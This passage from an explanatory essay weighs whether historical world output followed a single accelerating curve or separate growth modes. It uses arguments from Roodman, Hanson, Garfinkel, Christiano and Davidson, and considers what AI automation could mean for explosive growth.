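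The three-mode version also has some trouble with recent growth. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. Hanson explained the slower growth of the time by saying that the world was still in the middle of the transition, and that the industrial mode would become the larger part of the economy only in 2020. But the latest doubling of GWP took 19 years, so growth has not moved towards 12%.

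Roodman's main objection to a sum of exponentials is theoretical. Taken literally, the sum means that the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago, too small to notice, and have been growing at the same rate ever since. Unlike Kremer's model, it also doesn't explain how the state of the economy at one time determines what happens next. Hanson knew that the modes needed an explanation, and suggested that a faster mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. Roodman had not seen a simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes, and wanted to find one.

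### Is one curve simpler?

Christiano's case for the single curve begins with simplicity. Roodman's model has four adjustable parameters, and a model with three exponentials has more. Even if the two kinds of model start out equally likely, that probability is spread over more combinations of values for the model with more parameters, so each combination starts out less likely. A good fit from the best combination of growth modes therefore does not by itself settle the comparison. Christiano also sees no reason to think that two sudden jumps are initially more plausible than a continuous but noisy rise.

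He backed this up by fitting curves to the output of various random growth models. Two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted well even when the underlying process was continuous. A noisy hyperbola can therefore look like a series of steps, which is the reverse of Garfinkel's concern that a step can look like a hyperbola. This weakens the argument based on the sudden surges in the radiocarbon graphs.

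Christiano's other main argument is that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. The growth rate in the table rises in every period from 1500 to the present, whereas a jump from one constant rate to another would produce two flat stretches. The data are also best for these centuries. He suspects that people take the three-exponential model seriously only because of a traditional belief in agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that Garfinkel can't rely on that belief while dismissing other guesswork about the past.

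Garfinkel replies that he isn't committed to exponentials. He called Hanson's model the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, below some rough upper limit. There is no particular reason to expect a transition that took a few hundred years and spread unevenly from country to country to look like the sum of two exponentials. Growth was clearly much faster between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but the population figures for most of the world are rough guesses throughout those centuries, so the exact shape of the curve means little.

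He also pointed to the Columbian exchange, the transfer of plants, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Potatoes and maize grew on land that was poor for wheat or rice, and many historians think they caused much of the population surge in Europe and China. If so, part of the acceleration after 1500 came from a one-off event rather than from the size of the economy. Christiano agreed that China's very fast growth in this period sounded like a blip. The size of the effect is uncertain because Nunn and Qian's estimate for the potato relied partly on the atlas. Garfinkel conceded that one could see the exchange as a result of technological progress.

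These replies defeat the argument that the data after 1500 rule out any transition, since the data rule out only a sudden one. But a transition of unspecified shape lasting several centuries would fit almost any record of those years, so the actual record gives it little support. The single curve makes a riskier prediction, so the rise in growth from 1500 to the 1960s gives it some support. The later slowdown counts against it. World output grew by about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 but by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, when the economy was more than five times larger. Christiano counts this slowdown as one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, though he notes that Hanson's model did not predict it either.

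*A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay on the blog Cold Takes that refers to this debate, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. Garfinkel could accept most of that, but he questions how much a reasonable fit shows. He argues that whenever something's growth rate has recently gone up a lot, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably, but more often than not the cause will turn out to be a one-off change.

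## Decide what caused the acceleration and what it implies for AI

We can't tell from the population and output figures which curve is right, so the choice depends partly on why growth sped up. If it sped up because a growing population produced more ideas, the same feedback has operated since the first farmers, and anything that strengthened it again should speed up growth further. If it sped up because some barrier fell around the time of the Industrial Revolution, the millennia before it are a poor guide to the future, although another barrier could still fall.

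### Garfinkel's case for a phase transition

In his addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel notes that most prominent economic historians seem to favor a phase transition as the explanation for the acceleration. Joel Mokyr, for example, argues that earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press often transformed an industry, but progress then slowed or stopped. He argues that the British inventions after about 1760 instead led to a continuing stream of new ones.

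Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that expanding trade created a boom in England, especially in textiles, and made wages unusually high. Because England also had very cheap coal, it was profitable to develop labour-saving machines that would not have paid for themselves elsewhere. In his account, these machines raised output per worker and therefore wages, which made it profitable to invent more of them. The cycle then spread to other countries.

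Garfinkel also finds it hard to use population to explain where the Industrial Revolution happened. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but historians usually think its technology hardly progressed in this period. In one set of estimates he cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840.

Christiano treats Britain's lead as noise. He argues that a few centuries make little difference over 10,000 years, and he thinks there is a good chance that China would have been innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years. This is a fair defense of Kremer's theory, which concerns the world as a whole. But it leaves the time and place of the Industrial Revolution, which historians most want to explain, almost entirely to chance.

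Population also poorly explains why some modern countries grow much faster than others. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and Garfinkel attributes the gap to institutions. He argues that if bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar barriers may have held back every country before the Industrial Revolution.

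Farming economies faced physical limits too. On a fixed amount of land, doubling the workers and tools produces much less than twice the harvest. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could power only what stood next to it. Fossil fuels removed the limit on energy, but Garfinkel accepts that coal hardly mattered before the 19th century, so it can't explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800. He attributes much of that growth to new crops and wider markets.

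Garfinkel offers a deliberately unfair thought experiment to show what he finds implausible about Kremer's theory. He imagines that the Earth of 10,000 BC had been large enough to hold as many hunter-gatherers as there were people in 2020. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's equation implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon have innovated faster than we do.

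### Two replies about causes

Roodman replied that economists already count institutions and culture as technology, a term they use for anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs. A larger population could also make these improve faster, because more societies would be trying different arrangements and setting examples for others. Garfinkel doubted that institutions and culture accumulate the way ideas do. Roodman is right that Kremer's model includes institutions, but the model also requires them to improve faster as population grows, and the two Koreas show that bad institutions can survive for decades next door to much better ones.

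Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, financial institutions and organized research. Christiano replied that so many causes would produce a jump in growth only if something made them change together. If each raised growth at an unrelated time, growth would rise in many small steps, much as it would along a single accelerating curve. Christiano could see a reason for them to change together at the start of farming, when the food people grew overtook the food they found, but not in the Industrial Revolution.

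Garfinkel answered that we can believe the changes happened within the same few centuries without knowing why. He also doubted that they were independent, since historians often describe one as causing another, though he admitted these accounts are "never all that satisfying". Allen's account links several of the changes, but it mainly explains growth from the 19th century onward. Growth had already sped up by then, and Christiano said this earlier acceleration was mostly what he wanted to forecast.

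The historians' evidence makes it fairly believable that industrial economies grow differently from farming ones. It is much weaker evidence that growth was not already accelerating before industrialization.

### Kremer's prediction depends on two uncertain numbers

Even if population did drive innovation, growth need not have been hyperbolic. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that US research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay that doubts AI will cause explosive growth, discusses an estimate from the same work that technology grows by about 0.32% in the long run for every 1% that research effort grows.

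In Kremer's equation, technology's growth rate is δ × P^λ × A^(φ−1). For this to stay constant, technology must grow λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the number of people looking for ideas. Setting that ratio to 0.32, with λ = 1, gives φ − 1 of about −3.1. The exponent b is then

b = λ + (φ − 1)/3 = 1 − 3.1/3 ≈ −0.03

which is practically zero, so population grows exponentially and never reaches a singularity. A different λ would not help, because as long as the ratio stays at 0.32, b stays just below zero.

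The result is just as sensitive to Kremer's generous one-third share for land. If the share is one fifth, b becomes 1 − 3.1/5, or about 0.38, and growth is hyperbolic again. This supports Garfinkel's warning that the estimation method matters.

Modern American research is a doubtful guide to how farmers discovered better seeds, so it doesn't show that b was zero in the past. Roodman infers from the long-run GWP series that there is no clear trend over history in how hard ideas are to find. But that inference relies on the hyperbolic model, so it isn't independent evidence for that model.

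### The forecast of 2047

Roodman's median date for infinite GWP, 2047, has a standard error of 8 years, so the usual 95% margin is about 16 years either way. That margin assumes the model is right and covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median. The date also depends on the choice of data. Starting the series a million years ago and using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060, and using population instead of GWP gives 2175. Cutting off the GWP series in 2000 gives 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data made the median date 16 years later.

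The forecast keeps moving back because the model bases growth on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth rate. Tom Davidson, who studied the model while working on *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, thought its forecasts came too early partly because it starts from growth of about 7% when actual growth is about 3%. Without the random shocks, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1/(b × growth rate). With b = 0.55, growth of 7% gives about 26 years, close to Roodman's date, while 3% gives about 61 years, or around 2080.

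Davidson made a similar correction to the full model. Its median date for growth first reaching 30% a year was 2043. When he started it from 3.5% growth, the average of the previous two decades, the date moved to about 2075. He didn't think this necessarily made the model better, since recent growth could have been unusually slow.

He also had a more basic objection to using Roodman's model to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Kremer's feedback loop broke in about 1880, when families began to shrink as incomes rose. Advanced AI might restore the loop if extra output could pay for extra AI workers, but the model can't predict when, because it assumes that the loop is already working.

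Roodman interprets the infinities as a sign of instability, either upward or downward. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources. Output takes off as before, but then the resources run out and output falls to zero.

### Another jump is possible without a hyperbola

If growth came in separate modes, another mode could still follow. Hanson assumed that the next change would resemble earlier ones. In the three-mode version of his model, the economy doubled roughly 150 to 250 times as fast in each new mode as in the one before. If the next mode sped up by the same ratios from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

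That range is less precise than it looks because it rests on three past changes, and in one of them the earlier "mode" is the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. Hanson's four-curve version gives a range from about 18 days to four years. The timing is no more reliable, since the three-mode version put the next change in 1976 or 1996, both before the paper's 2000 revision.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, and thinks that it, like the hyperbola, suggests a dramatic acceleration is likely this century.

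Garfinkel agrees that growth modes don't rule out another acceleration. He wrote that someone who was fully convinced growth had jumped twice, and had only that record to go on, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He set no deadline, so this is not a forecast for this century.

The chance of a jump within a century depends heavily on how we count past opportunities. For example, if we count farming and industry as two jumps in 12,000 years and assume a jump is equally likely in any year, the chance is less than 2% per century.

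Christiano instead expects growth to change on a timescale set by how fast the economy is already growing, so he would count doublings. GWP has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BC. Two jumps in 15.5 doublings is a chance of about 13% per doubling. At 3% growth the economy doubles about 4.3 times in a century, so the chance of at least one jump is

1 − 0.87^4.3 ≈ 45%

Counting by doublings seems more sensible, because far more happens in a modern century than in an ancient one. But two events are too few to estimate a rate confidently. The farming jump also falls at the start of the series, and leaving it out cuts the 45% to about 25%. Christiano himself would raise the chance of stagnation after several decades of slow growth. He summarizes what history implies about an imminent takeoff as "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a real change from assuming the future will resemble the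 recent past.

### The argument from AI itself

The more direct argument for explosive growth starts with what AI might do. In his 2021 report, Davidson uses history as one argument, but he also takes models built to explain steady modern growth and asks what happens if machines can replace workers. Most of these models then predict explosive growth. Karnofsky also separates the theoretical argument from the historical one. He writes that if history turned out not to fit an accelerating curve, the theoretical case would stand, but the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

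As a rough rule, if research effort keeps pace with output, growth accelerates when the shares of output due to inputs that expand with output, plus the 0.32 from research, add up to more than 1. This is why replacing labour matters so much.

| Economy | Inputs that expand with output | Total with 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's farming economy | People, about 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Modern economy | Capital, about 0.33 | 0.65 |
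| AI does all the work | Everything but natural resources, about 0.90 | 1.22 |

The capital share is a conventional round number, and the 10% for natural resources is the value Roodman uses in his simulations. The farming total is almost exactly 1, which is why Kremer's prediction was so fragile. The total for full automation is well above 1 and would stay above 1 even with fairly large errors. It assumes that AI can do practically all work, but it doesn't depend on estimates of the population in AD 1.

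Partial automation is harder to judge. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic literature, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such cases. In the model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

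This result is striking because 5% is so little. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated when the six years begin.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the assumption of a constant λ, which such models share with Kremer's. Under this assumption, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't hold without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some improvements before they can start on others. AI researchers would face similar delays, since many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

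The outcome then depends on how quickly new tools allow more researchers to work usefully at once. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual explosion follows, but if they improve more slowly, the explosion could take longer or not happen at all. Trammell still considers a technological explosion probable, but says that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. One could measure this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

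The Foundation for American Innovation essay raises doubts that apply even if research goes well. It argues that the 0.32 would fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew, unless there were a major technological breakthrough. Automation also makes some goods cheap, so people spend more of their income on whatever still needs human labour, and slow progress there limits growth in total output. Similarly, Anton Howes, an economic historian, commented on Garfinkel's post that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

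Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI will take over the last human tasks, and Bronze Age growth rates don't help us estimate that.

In his later work *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, usually transform societies very gradually. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, he thinks the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He therefore takes the possibility of another great transition seriously without relying on a growth curve to predict it.

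When Davidson wrote his 2021 report, there was no sign of such a transition in economic growth. Income per person in the most advanced economies had grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and recent growth was, if anything, slower.

But such figures might not give much warning. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up 10% of the economy, it would be adding about 5 percentage points to annual growth. If it doubled every year, then a little over three years earlier it would have made up about 1% of the economy and added about 1 point to growth, which people could easily mistake for an ordinary good year.
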